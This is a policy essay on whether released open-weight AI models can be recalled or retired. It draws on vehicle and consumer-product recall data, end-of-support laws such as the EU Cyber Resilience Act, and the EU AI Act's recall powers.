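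The argument is sound within limits, and it explains why an irreversible release doesn't have to be harmful forever. But an equal model has to be as useful to an attacker. A hosted model with the same abilities doesn't count if its safeguards work, though Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that they do. An adequate defence also has to be in use, so a fix that most people haven't installed doesn't end the period of extra risk.

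### How far open models trail closed ones

The time until an equal model appears depends on how close the leading developers are to each other. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the best recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

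AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, some within reach of a technically minded beginner and others that would normally require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The second was a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. Nobody was defending the simulated networks either, so the results don't show how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

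The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and running a model on one's own machines could cost a different amount. Still, they are evidence against Tabarrok's suggestion that cheap leading models will draw people away from open ones, at least for this kind of work.

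Other measurements give different gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its figure on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2, was still well behind the leading US models when the British and American institutes tested it on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in part of Google Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All these comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that those internal models are far ahead of open ones and that the gap is probably widening.

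AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later. Fasano and colleagues say it has strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview's, but they don't say the two are equal.

For estimating lifetime risk, this gap mainly measures how long defenders have to prepare. If they can use a closed model for six months before attackers have an equally good open one, they can spend that time finding and fixing flaws. The marginal risk of a newly released open model depends instead on how long it remains the best one available to attackers. In the summer of 2026 that period was short. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking in June, Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, and GLM-5.3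 followed in August. A developer could reasonably have claimed that withholding any one of them would have delayed attackers by only a month or two.

There is some early evidence of how much harm followed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Lambert thought cyber incidents would have increased, but more as an acceleration of an existing trend than as a sudden change, and little seemed to have happened in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Then, in October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed. Lambert was nervous about the original view and doubted that "fine" was the right word, but largely kept to it, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone using the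 Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get people to visit the page.

A couple of months without a major incident are weak evidence about the risk from a model that people may keep for years. They count against predictions of immediate disaster, but they are little help in predicting what attackers will manage to do with the same weights once they have better tools.

### How small increases add up

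The marginal-risk argument can go wrong when several developers use it at once. If two developers publish the weights of equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that attackers would have had the capability without its release, because the other model was available. Each release then has a marginal risk of zero, even though attackers have the capability only because of the two releases.

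Something similar happens when models improve gradually. Suppose each release raises the number of successful attacks 5% above its level the day before. After 14 releases the number has nearly doubled, yet a rule that accepted any increase under 10% would have allowed every one. At the pace of mid-2026, when a new leading open model appeared every month or two, 14 releases might take about two years. Bengio and colleagues warned about this compounding.

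One solution is to keep the baseline fixed. A regulator could compare every release in 2027 with the situation at the start of that year, or assess how much risk all open models add as a group. Kapoor and colleagues allow for various baselines, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model only through a hosted service. But people have to agree on a baseline, which Zhang notes is often difficult.

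However, a fixed baseline can count harm that older models would have caused anyway as part of a new release's risk. If attackers already have an equal model, a developer that holds back its own may give up real benefits and prevent nothing. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework doesn't weigh those benefits against the risk. Marginal risk is probably best for a developer judging what it would achieve by not releasing a model, and the cumulative total for a government judging how much danger it has to defend against. People go wrong when they treat a low marginal figure as evidence that the total is low.

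### Hacking compared with biology

How long a capability stays dangerous also depends on what it threatens. Hacking exploits flaws in particular software. People can fix those flaws, and they can use the same open model to find them. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. An old model may eventually be of little use against well-maintained systems, even if copies of it remain.

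Defenders do have some disadvantages, since they have to guard against every way in while an attacker needs to find only one, and system owners are often slow to install fixes. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggested AI may favour attackers in the short term. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, but they recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready for users and then delivering it faster. Both measures would make an old model less useful to attackers without anyone having to find or change its copies.

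A biological capability probably lasts much longer. People can't install an update that makes them immune to a new disease, and developing, producing and distributing a vaccine takes time. Mcmurchie expects some capabilities, particularly biological ones, to be just as deadly in 2035 as they are now. As a rough calculation, if repairs halved the usefulness of a hacking capability every year, ten years of risk would add up to about 1.4 years at the starting level. If a biological capability stayed equally useful, the risk would add up to the full ten years, or about seven times as much. The difference may be smaller because new software keeps creating new targets for hackers.

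The size of the biological risk is much harder to estimate than its duration. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that two recent studies had found no significant advantage from language models over ordinary internet access for the information an attack would require. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the practical work. Models have improved a great deal since then. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting lab work. This weakens the older evidence, because troubleshooting is closer to the practical skill that a novice lacks. But an attacker would still have to get the materials and carry out the work, and test scores don't measure how many more people could make a weapon.

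When an equally capable open model appears, the marginal risk of the earlier release falls to nearly nothing, as it does for hacking, but the biological danger remains and two models can now help with it. Only better defences would reduce the total risk, such as stricter company checks on orders for synthetic DNA, earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production. These would work against someone using any model, including an old copy that nobody knows about.

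## How product recalls work and how many units they reach

To recall faulty copies of its model, a developer would have to find the people who hold them and get the copies returned, repaired or disabled, as makers of cars, phones and baby products do with faulty units. US agencies have measured the results of product recalls for years.

### The steps of a recall

NHTSA, the road safety agency, describes the procedure for US car recalls in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). Either the agency or the manufacturer may find a defect and decide that it needs a recall. The manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days, according to GAO's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), an audit for Congress. The manufacturer then traces the owners, mostly through state registration records, and must mail each one a letter within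 60 days of its report. If the repair isn't ready by then, the company must write again when it is. Dealers do the repair for free. The manufacturer reports its progress every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

Almost all of these duties fall on the manufacturer. GAO notes that federal law doesn't require individual owners to get the repair.

NHTSA measures the result with a simple formula:

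completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

NHTSA (2026) reports on a small recall of 1,716 Toyotas whose driver's airbag might not inflate. Toyota had fixed 660 of them by its first quarterly report, 1,104 by the second and 1,245 by the third, but only 1,389 by the sixth, in July 2026. Repairs slowed much as software patching does. Toyota also listed 135 cars as unreachable. It had fixed 81% of all the recalled cars, or 88% of those not listed as unreachable.

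A formula like this could be badly misleading for open weights. If a developer could identify only 1,000 of 100,000 holders, and 900 of those installed a fix, the formula would give a rate of 90% even though more than 99% of the copies were still faulty.

### Completion rates for cars and household goods

By the fifth quarterly report on each recall, major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the cars they recalled between 2010 and 2022. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls in 2015 to 69% for those in 2022. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a slightly higher average, 65.8%, for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022. NHTSA relies on manufacturers' counts, which it can't verify.

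The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of household goods and negotiates most of them with the company. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases from the 2014 to 2016 fiscal years. That is similar to the rate for cars, but it includes goods still in warehouses and shops. Among goods that consumers already had, the rate was about 6%, according to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018). The lower figure is the better comparison for open weights because a downloaded copy is already in its holder's hands, while removing a model from a hub is more like clearing a shop's shelves.

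The 6% probably understates how many people dealt with the hazard. Someone who hears that a $15 toy is dangerous may throw it away without telling CPSC. At the workshop Charles Samuels, a lawyer, argued that the agency should count only products still in use. But the 6% also includes people who asked for a repair kit and never fitted it. Nancy Cowles of the safety group Kids in Danger pointed out that the data covered only closed cases, so some of the worst recalls may have been missing.

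Completion rates also vary widely between recalls. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) compares new and old Toyota Camrys recalled in 2013, and the other reports contain similar contrasts.

| What differs | Lower rate | Higher rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the car | 37% for a 2003 Camry | 88% for a 2013 Camry | NHTSA |
| Wait for the repair | About 50% after a year or more | About 80% within 60 days | NHTSA |
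| Price of the product | 4% below $20 | About 32% at $10,000 or more | CPSC |
| How the owner hears | 6% through a press release | About 50% through direct notice | CPSC |

Old cars are less likely to be repaired in a recall, partly because their owners are hard to find. These owners have often bought the car second-hand and no longer visit the manufacturer's dealers. NHTSA says that in older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired cars each year change owners or have an owner who moves house. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be getting its letters.

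The gap between direct notice and press releases may overstate the value of a contact list, since companies are more likely to have one for expensive products. Still, some of the best results came from two recalls, each of roughly 200,000 personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. These are the closest thing to medical equipment in the CPSC data. The companies knew how to reach the users, who had good reason to want a working device.

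A poor remedy can greatly reduce the number of units a recall reaches. When Fisher-Price recalled its inclined baby sleepers in April 2019, it gave some owners only a voucher for another of its products. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) calls the number of returns astonishingly low and reports at least eight infant deaths after the recall. The advocacy group thinks the voucher discouraged some owners from returning their sleepers, though it didn't measure how many.

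### The Takata airbags

Takata made airbag inflators that can explode when the airbag opens and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. The explosions have killed 28 people in the United States and injured about 400, according to the car-trade site Dealership Guy. The inflators become more dangerous as they age, especially in hot, humid places. The recall began in 2014 and grew to cover 67 million airbags in cars from 19 manufacturers.

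Replacement parts were scarce at first, and by October 2015 dealers had replaced only 22.5% of the 23.4 million airbags then under recall. NHTSA took over the schedule and put the riskiest cars first, and manufacturers began contacting owners at least once a month. In one door-to-door trial, nearly half of the registration details were wrong. Many owners who did get a letter mistakenly thought the only risk was that the airbag might not inflate. In its 2026 report, NHTSA recommends blunt words such as "kill" and "explode".

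Recall notices from other organisations often got more vehicles repaired than notices from manufacturers. Letters from state vehicle departments led to repair rates two to three times as high as those from manufacturers' letters alone. A toll-road operator in Virginia emailed about 37,000 customers, and completion rates were eight to ten times those of other methods. These weren't controlled experiments, so some of the difference may come from who received the messages.

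Some of the most dangerous cars eventually had high repair rates. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018. For high-risk Hondas from 2001 to 2003, the rate reached 96%.

GAO put the overall completion rate for the Takata airbag recall at almost 80% in January 2024. But The Truth About Cars' *Decade-Long Recall Effort Leaves Millions of Airbags Unrepaired*, using data from the vehicle-history company CARFAX, reported that over 6.4 million vehicles still had the faulty airbags a decade into the recall. Two years later, Dealership Guy, also using CARFAX data, put the number at more than 4.8 million, or about 12% of the vehicles involved. CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026) reports that in February FCA was still telling owners of affected vehicles not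 to drive them.

Even a recall with government supervision and years of reminders can leave about a tenth of the recalled units persistently unrepaired. Part of the recent decline in that share probably comes from people scrapping old cars, which will eventually remove the rest. Model weights don't wear out, although people do stop using old models.

Australia did much better by temporarily refusing to register unrepaired cars. NHTSA credits the ban with a completion rate of 99.9%. The agency has no power to force American owners to repair their cars, and it warns that a registration ban would hurt poorer households most, since they tend to own older cars.

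### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7, a phone that cost about $900, in August 2016. In mid-September, it formally recalled 1 million of them in the United States, where it had received 92 reports of batteries overheating, including 26 of burns, according to Fortune (2016). Some of the replacement phones caught fire too, and Samsung extended the recall to them in October.

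Owners could exchange the phone or get a refund. Fortune reported that Samsung also offered a $100 credit to those who chose another Samsung phone and $25 to everyone else. Owners had returned about 85% of the phones by early November (Weiss, 2016, *Samsung*). The company then released an update that limited charging to 60% of battery capacity to push the remaining owners to return theirs.

On 9 December, Samsung said owners had returned more than 93% of the recalled phones in the United States. It announced another update that would stop the rest from charging or working as mobile devices. T-Mobile began sending the update to customers later that month, and Fortune reported that AT&T, Verizon and Sprint would follow.

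Samsung's recall reached a larger share of units in about three months than most car recalls reach in over a year. The phones were new and expensive, the phone companies knew who their customers were, and the fault threatened the owner directly. Samsung could also send updates to the phones, though an owner who kept a phone offline could have avoided the final one. Carmakers are starting to use remote updates too. NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls have very high completion rates when the manufacturer can send the fix as a software update, because the owner has to do very little.

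### Recalling a model from a company

These cases suggest that a recall works best when the maker can trace the owner, the owner wants the remedy, the remedy is worth the effort, and someone can disable any units left unfixed. Some of these conditions hold when a company openly runs a downloaded model with a defect, such as a tendency to write insecure code.

The developer can trace the company if it registered before downloading the model or signed a commercial licence. Suppose holders responded at CPSC's rates, 50% with direct notice and 6% without. A recall would reach about 10% of copies if a tenth of holders had registered, and 28% if half had. The rates for models could be very different, but the example illustrates how much a recall's reach depends on knowing who has a copy. A register would also miss people who got the model from a mirror or a contractor, much as a car dealer's records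 miss second-hand buyers. Cloud companies and inference hosts know their current customers, so they could pass on warnings as the state vehicle departments did.

The company would normally want the fix, at least if it understood the danger and bore some of the harm. Whether the fix is worth the trouble depends largely on how much the company has changed the model. Manufacturers made Takata repairs easier by sending mechanics to people's homes, and a developer could similarly help companies carry their fine-tuning over to the corrected model. The developer should also try to have the fix ready when it announces the recall, although delay probably matters less than the car figures suggest, because the Takata recalls combined late parts with old cars.

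The developer can't disable the company's copy the way Samsung disabled its phones. A cloud provider could shut down a machine it rents out, and a regulator could order the company to stop using the model, much as Australia kept unrepaired cars off the road. The European Commission can request that a developer recall a model, but the developer would still have to find everyone who has a copy.

Checking that a model recall had worked would also be hard. An owner who returns a phone no longer has it, but a company can delete a model and still have a copy in a backup. An auditor could inspect the company's running systems. That may be enough if the recall is for a defect, since a forgotten backup does no harm until somebody uses it.

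A partial recall would therefore be well worthwhile. If all copies were equally risky, correcting 61% of them would prevent about 61% of the future harm. A developer could prevent a larger share by starting with the largest deployers, as NHTSA started with the riskiest cars. If 50 equally large deployers served 70% of a model's users, persuading 40 of them to switch would protect 56% of users, even if nobody else responded.

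### Recalling a model from a malicious individual

Suppose someone has downloaded a model to get help with a weapon. They may have given a false name or used a mirror site, so the developer probably can't trace them. They don't want a safer version, and a clearer recall letter won't change that. Offering money for the weights wouldn't help much either. Samsung's customers had to give up their phones to get the refund, but this person could hand in one copy of the weights and keep another.

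Nobody can remotely disable a copy of a model on a computer that stays offline. A registration ban wouldn't work as it did in Australia, because drivers need public roads, whereas people can use a model in private. The police could seize someone's computer, but they would first have to identify that person and have a reason to investigate them, and they might not find every copy.

Even a completion rate of 99.9% would therefore reduce this danger very little, since people planning an attack would be the least likely to give up their copies. A recall notice could also increase the danger. Car owners respond better when a notice describes the danger plainly, but malicious people would learn from a plain description of a misuse capability which version to save, as Civitai's users saved its banned models.

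The recall could still reduce misuse of copies that other people run on inference hosts or exposed home computers. That would help more against scams and sexual images than against weapons.

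## End-of-support rules and forced retirement of old products

End-of-support rules deal with faults that nobody has found yet, whereas a recall begins when someone finds one. Once a maker stops writing fixes, any flaw found later stays unfixed on every machine that still runs the product, and attackers look for such machines. Governments and companies have tried four approaches to this problem.

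| Approach | Example | Who has to act | What happens to old copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an end date | British rules on connected products | The maker | Owners may keep them |
| Guarantee a minimum period | EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker | Owners may keep them and get fixes until the date |
| Order removal | US directive on federal network equipment | The user | The user takes them out of service |
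| Charge for extra years | Windows 10 | The maker offers, the user pays | Those who enrol get fixes for longer |

### Published dates in Britain and security plans for US medical devices

Since 29 April 2024, British law has required makers of connected consumer products, such as phones, smart televisions and cameras, to state how long they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum, so a maker could comply by promising only a few months. Most laptops and desktop computers are exempt.

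The British rule requires makers to publish a support period so that buyers can compare products. In the United States, which has no general rule of this kind, Federal Trade Commission staff looked up 184 connected products in 2024 and could not find a support period for 163 of them. But a published date doesn't show that the British rule lengthened support, since a maker may announce the period it had already planned. A good test would compare the support periods of similar products before and after the rule took effect in April 2024, but there seems to be little evidence of that kind.

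Since 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for a new medical device that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale. They must also list the device's software components, and the FDA asks in its guidance for the date when support for each component ends. These dates can show, for example, that a scanner built to last 15 years depends on an operating system with five years of support left.

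The law doesn't set how many years a company must support a device. The FDA has strong influence over new devices because it can refuse an application that lacks a plan, but it has less over older ones, and hospitals can keep using machines it cleared a decade ago. The law has changed what companies file, but it will take years to learn whether hospitals now install fixes sooner, because they replace equipment slowly.

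### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes further by guaranteeing a minimum support period. It covers hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

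Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must estimate how long people will use a product and deal with its security flaws for that long. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, says that five years is not the default and that a product with a longer expected life needs longer support. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends and, where feasible, display a notice on that date. Security updates are generally free, and each one must stay available for at least ten years.

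Software makers can shorten this commitment. They may stop fixing an old version once its users can move to the newest one free of charge and without additional costs. Under the draft guidance, staff time and routine testing don't count as additional costs, but having to buy new hardware does.

A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, a more detailed report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must inform affected users. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day.

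It is too early to tell whether the Act has changed much, because the support period isn't yet compulsory and reporting began less than three months ago. Even the 24-hour deadline may be hard to check. The 24 hours start when a manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, but ENISA's reporting platform opened without recording that time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide. The guide also mentions ENISA's finding that smaller companies know about the Act but often lack the practical ability to comply.

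### Whether the Act covers model weights

Nobody has settled whether model weights count as software under the Act. The March draft of the Commission's guidance does not mention them. The Commission adopted the final version on 27 July 2026. According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), that version leaves the overlap with the EU's AI Act to possible future guidance. Neither version is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority.

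The wording suggests that weights alone fall outside the Act's definition of software, which is the part of an information system that consists of computer code. Under the draft, code generally means either instructions that a processor runs directly or source code in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program reads. The Act's preamble also treats "software and data" as separate things. A court could still take a broader view, because the weights largely determine what the running program does. Many releases also include some ordinary code.

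A model inside a product is a much easier case. Suppose a toy company builds a small open-weight model into a talking toy that connects to the internet. The Act covers the toy, and the company has to handle security flaws in all the toy's components, including those made by others. It must check a component before using it, report any flaw it finds to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it writes. If the model's developer no longer maintains it, the toy company still has to protect its customers, perhaps by replacing the model or filtering what reaches it. So the Act can create a support period for a model even if the model's developer has no duty to support it.

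*AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, takes the same view of companies that build models into products sold under their own name. It adds that fine-tuning is a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which would make the result a new product with its own duties. That may be too broad a rule of thumb. Under the Commission's draft, the test is whether a change affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose, and a large change may not qualify if the maker planned for it and assessed it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff probably isn't a manufacturer, because it supplies nothing to the market.

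The Act generally doesn't cover software that people only use remotely, so it doesn't cover most hosted chatbots. But if the toy company wrote its own model service and the toy couldn't work without it, the service would count as part of the toy. If the toy company instead subscribed to another company's ready-made service, it would have to treat that service much like a purchased component.

Even where the Act applies, it covers only cybersecurity. A prompt that makes the toy send a child's recordings to a stranger exploits a security flaw, but a model's tendency to give bad medical advice probably isn't one. The reporting duty is narrower still, and applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited a flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Someone who gets help with a weapon from a model on their own computer owns that system, so the duty doesn't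 cover the most worrying kind of misuse.

The Act's start date also favours old releases. Under the guidance, every copy of a software version, whenever it is downloaded, counts as reaching the market when the maker first offers that version commercially. If weights did count as software, the support rules would therefore not cover a copy downloaded in 2030 of a commercial model first offered in 2025, unless somebody had substantially modified the model and supplied it again.

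### Open-source models and their stewards

Free and open-source software is exempt from the manufacturer's duties unless its publisher makes money from it, for instance by charging for it or using it to sell other services. Optional paid support usually doesn't remove the exemption, and donations rarely do.

Many open-weight models might not qualify as open source, which requires public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software. It isn't clear what would count as a model's source code. If it included the training data, most open-weight models would not qualify. Models whose licences forbid certain uses might not qualify either. A developer whose model didn't qualify would be a manufacturer only if it also supplied the model in the course of business, which a company can do without charging for it.

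The Act sets lighter duties for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that publishes free software intended for commercial use and keeps supporting it. Every steward must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. A steward that only manages the project's branding or collects donations has no reporting duties. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents that affect them, and one whose engineers work on the software must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Stewards don't owe users a five-year support period, and noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that they can't receive administrative fines.

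A company can be the manufacturer of a paid edition and the steward of a nearly identical free one. An AI company that sold one version of a model and gave away another might hold both roles, if weights counted as software.

A company that published a free model and then ignored it might have no duties at all, because an organisation must provide sustained support to count as a steward. That condition is reasonable for a volunteer, who might not share a small program if doing so brought years of obligations. It is a poor fit for a large AI developer, which could reduce its duties by abandoning its model sooner.

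### Removing old equipment from US federal networks

A manufacturer's duty to write fixes eventually ends, but its products may stay in use for many more years. In February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, the routers, firewalls and similar equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*, the order also covers equipment that contractors manage for the agencies. Its exceptions include operational technology, which controls physical machinery.

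GuidePoint Security's *What is CISA BOD 26-02?* gives the timetable:

| Date | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Install supported updates, unless this would harm essential functions |
| By May 2026 | Find and report devices on CISA's end-of-support list |
| By February 2027 | Remove devices already past their date, and list any others that are unsupported or will be within 12 months |
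| By August 2027 | Remove and replace the remaining unsupported devices |
| By February 2028 | Set up a process for continually finding edge devices |

More than half of this schedule is about finding equipment, which makes sense because an agency can't remove a router it has lost track of. The first removals aren't due until February 2027, so nobody can yet say how well the directive works.

CISA has also ordered removals at much shorter notice. In September 2025, hackers were attacking Cisco firewalls through two newly discovered flaws. CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive, ordered agencies to count all the affected devices, check them for break-ins, disconnect those past their support date and upgrade the rest. CISA announced a deadline of 26 September for the last two steps. That November, CISA found that some devices reported as patched were running a version that was still vulnerable.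 Someone therefore has to check the results of a removal order, and CISA could at least do that because it knew which agencies had to comply.

CISA has no such authority over households or most private companies. The FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a fact sheet the same February urging organisations to defend against attacks on unsupported edge devices, but organisations outside the US civilian government did not have to follow it.

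### Paying for more time on Windows 10

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Businesses could buy security updates for up to three more years. The price was $61 per machine for the first year and doubled each year, for a total of $427 over three years. Home users could get one extra year for $30, or for free if they backed up their settings to Microsoft's servers. After pressure from consumer groups, Microsoft dropped the charge for home users in the European Economic Area.

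The approaching deadline probably led many people to stop using Windows 10. StatCounter, which estimates market share from visits to websites, put Windows 10 at about 61% of Windows desktop computers in October 2024 and about 41% a year later, when free support ended. Some of the people who switched would have bought a new computer anyway. Many others were still using Windows 10, even though Microsoft had announced the date years earlier and could show reminders on their screens. Many of their computers didn't meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11, so they couldn't simply accept a free upgrade.

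When the price of support for an old product doubles every year, a company has a growing reason to replace the product but isn't cut off at once. The fees also help pay for the engineers who write the fixes. However, many owners may not get a fix that already exists, as happened with Windows XP before WannaCry. If an owner doesn't pay and the unpatched machine joins a botnet, much of the harm falls on other people.

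### What a support period for a model could promise

Companies that host models already publish retirement dates, when they shut off the old model. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut off copies that others have downloaded, but it could promise to announce flaws and publish corrected versions until a stated date.

The developer could announce flaws on a public page for each model and through a mailing list for deployers. The Commission's draft lets manufacturers share sensitive details only with the customers concerned, but a developer of open weights can rarely do this because it doesn't know who most of the holders are. A notice meant for all of them is in effect public. A public notice is acceptable for a defect that deployers can work around, for example with a filter. For a misuse capability, the developer would do better to promise only a general warning, since the details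 would mostly help people who want to use that capability.

A promise of corrected versions would have to be more specific for a model than for ordinary software. A replacement model twice the size might need new graphics processors, a cost that would stop a manufacturer from using the Act's shortcut. It is less clear whether the expense of repeating a fine-tuning run would count. The developer could spare users some of these costs by promising a corrected model of the same size and publishing the correction in a form that makers of derivatives can add to their own models. It would also have to keep the training data, the software and some people who understand them until the support period ended. Since some faults might need complete retraining, an honest developer would probably promise to publish either a correction or a statement that none is coming.

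It's hard to say how long support should last. Take the earlier invented example of 100,000 copies, a tenth of them persistent and the rest with a half-life of one year. If support ended after two years, 32,500 copies would still be running. After five years there would be about 12,800, most of them belonging to owners who never update, so a sixth year of corrections would do little good. A developer might also argue that people will use its model for only a year or two, which would justify a shorter period under a rule like the EU's, and download figures couldn't show whether that was true.

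The cost of support would grow with the number of releases. A developer that published four models a year and supported each for five years would eventually have 20 to maintain. Supporting only the newest would be much cheaper, but every deployer would then have to keep switching to the latest model. The company behind Ubuntu, a free operating system, has a compromise that might suit models. Every two years it publishes a release that it supports for at least five years. It supports the others for only nine months, so cautious users know which one to choose.

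A developer could also sell extra years of support to companies that can't move in time. This would be harder to enforce than Microsoft's scheme, since one customer could pass the corrected weights to others. Companies might still pay for help testing the correction and adapting it to their own derivatives.

A stated retirement date would help deployers plan, and their customers and insurers could ask what happens after it. A government could also tell its own agencies to stop using a model by that date, as CISA did with routers. But the date would not disable the model. Even if the developer built it into the program that runs the model, anyone with the weights could use a different program.

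End-of-support rules also don't generally try to make old versions disappear. The Cyber Resilience Act expressly allows manufacturers to keep public archives of them, as long as they warn users about the risks of unsupported software. An archive of old models would help researchers repeat experiments and help companies work out why their systems made certain decisions years earlier. Archiving a model would add little danger if the model had only defects and the warning was clear. If the model could enable serious misuse, the developer would have good reason to take down its own copy by the retirement date.

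## What existing laws and licences can require for released models

Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model limit the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, as most well-known language models can. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name, even for free.

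Under Article 93, a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate, and there is no special test for it. In public, the Commission treats recall as a last resort. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents and said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

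### How the Commission would enforce a request

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

A fine would normally come at the end of a long process. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those talks fail, it can demand documents, test the model and request measures. Providers of the most advanced models can also offer to reduce a risk themselves, and the Commission can make that promise binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary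 findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety and early evidence that the provider broke the law. It could, for example, stop the provider from supplying the model, which might end access to a hosted model within a day. For an open-weight model, the order would only close the official download page, and people had copied WizardLM-2 within hours.

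So far, the Commission seems to have used only the early steps. The first formal requests date from 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Staffing may limit what it can do next. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published in May, Christoph (2026) described the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small and said that few outside experts were qualified to test them. Open weights make it easier to get access to a model, since the Commission can download it like anyone else.

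The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models supplied before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Qwen2 and Gemma2, two of the three model families SentinelLABS found most often on exposed machines. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, too late for the extended deadline.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for downloaded weights

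The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning working products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them. Under *Article 3*, withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled once deployers have it. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider's options would be roughly these:

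| Request | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Block some users or uses | Limit downloads from its own page |
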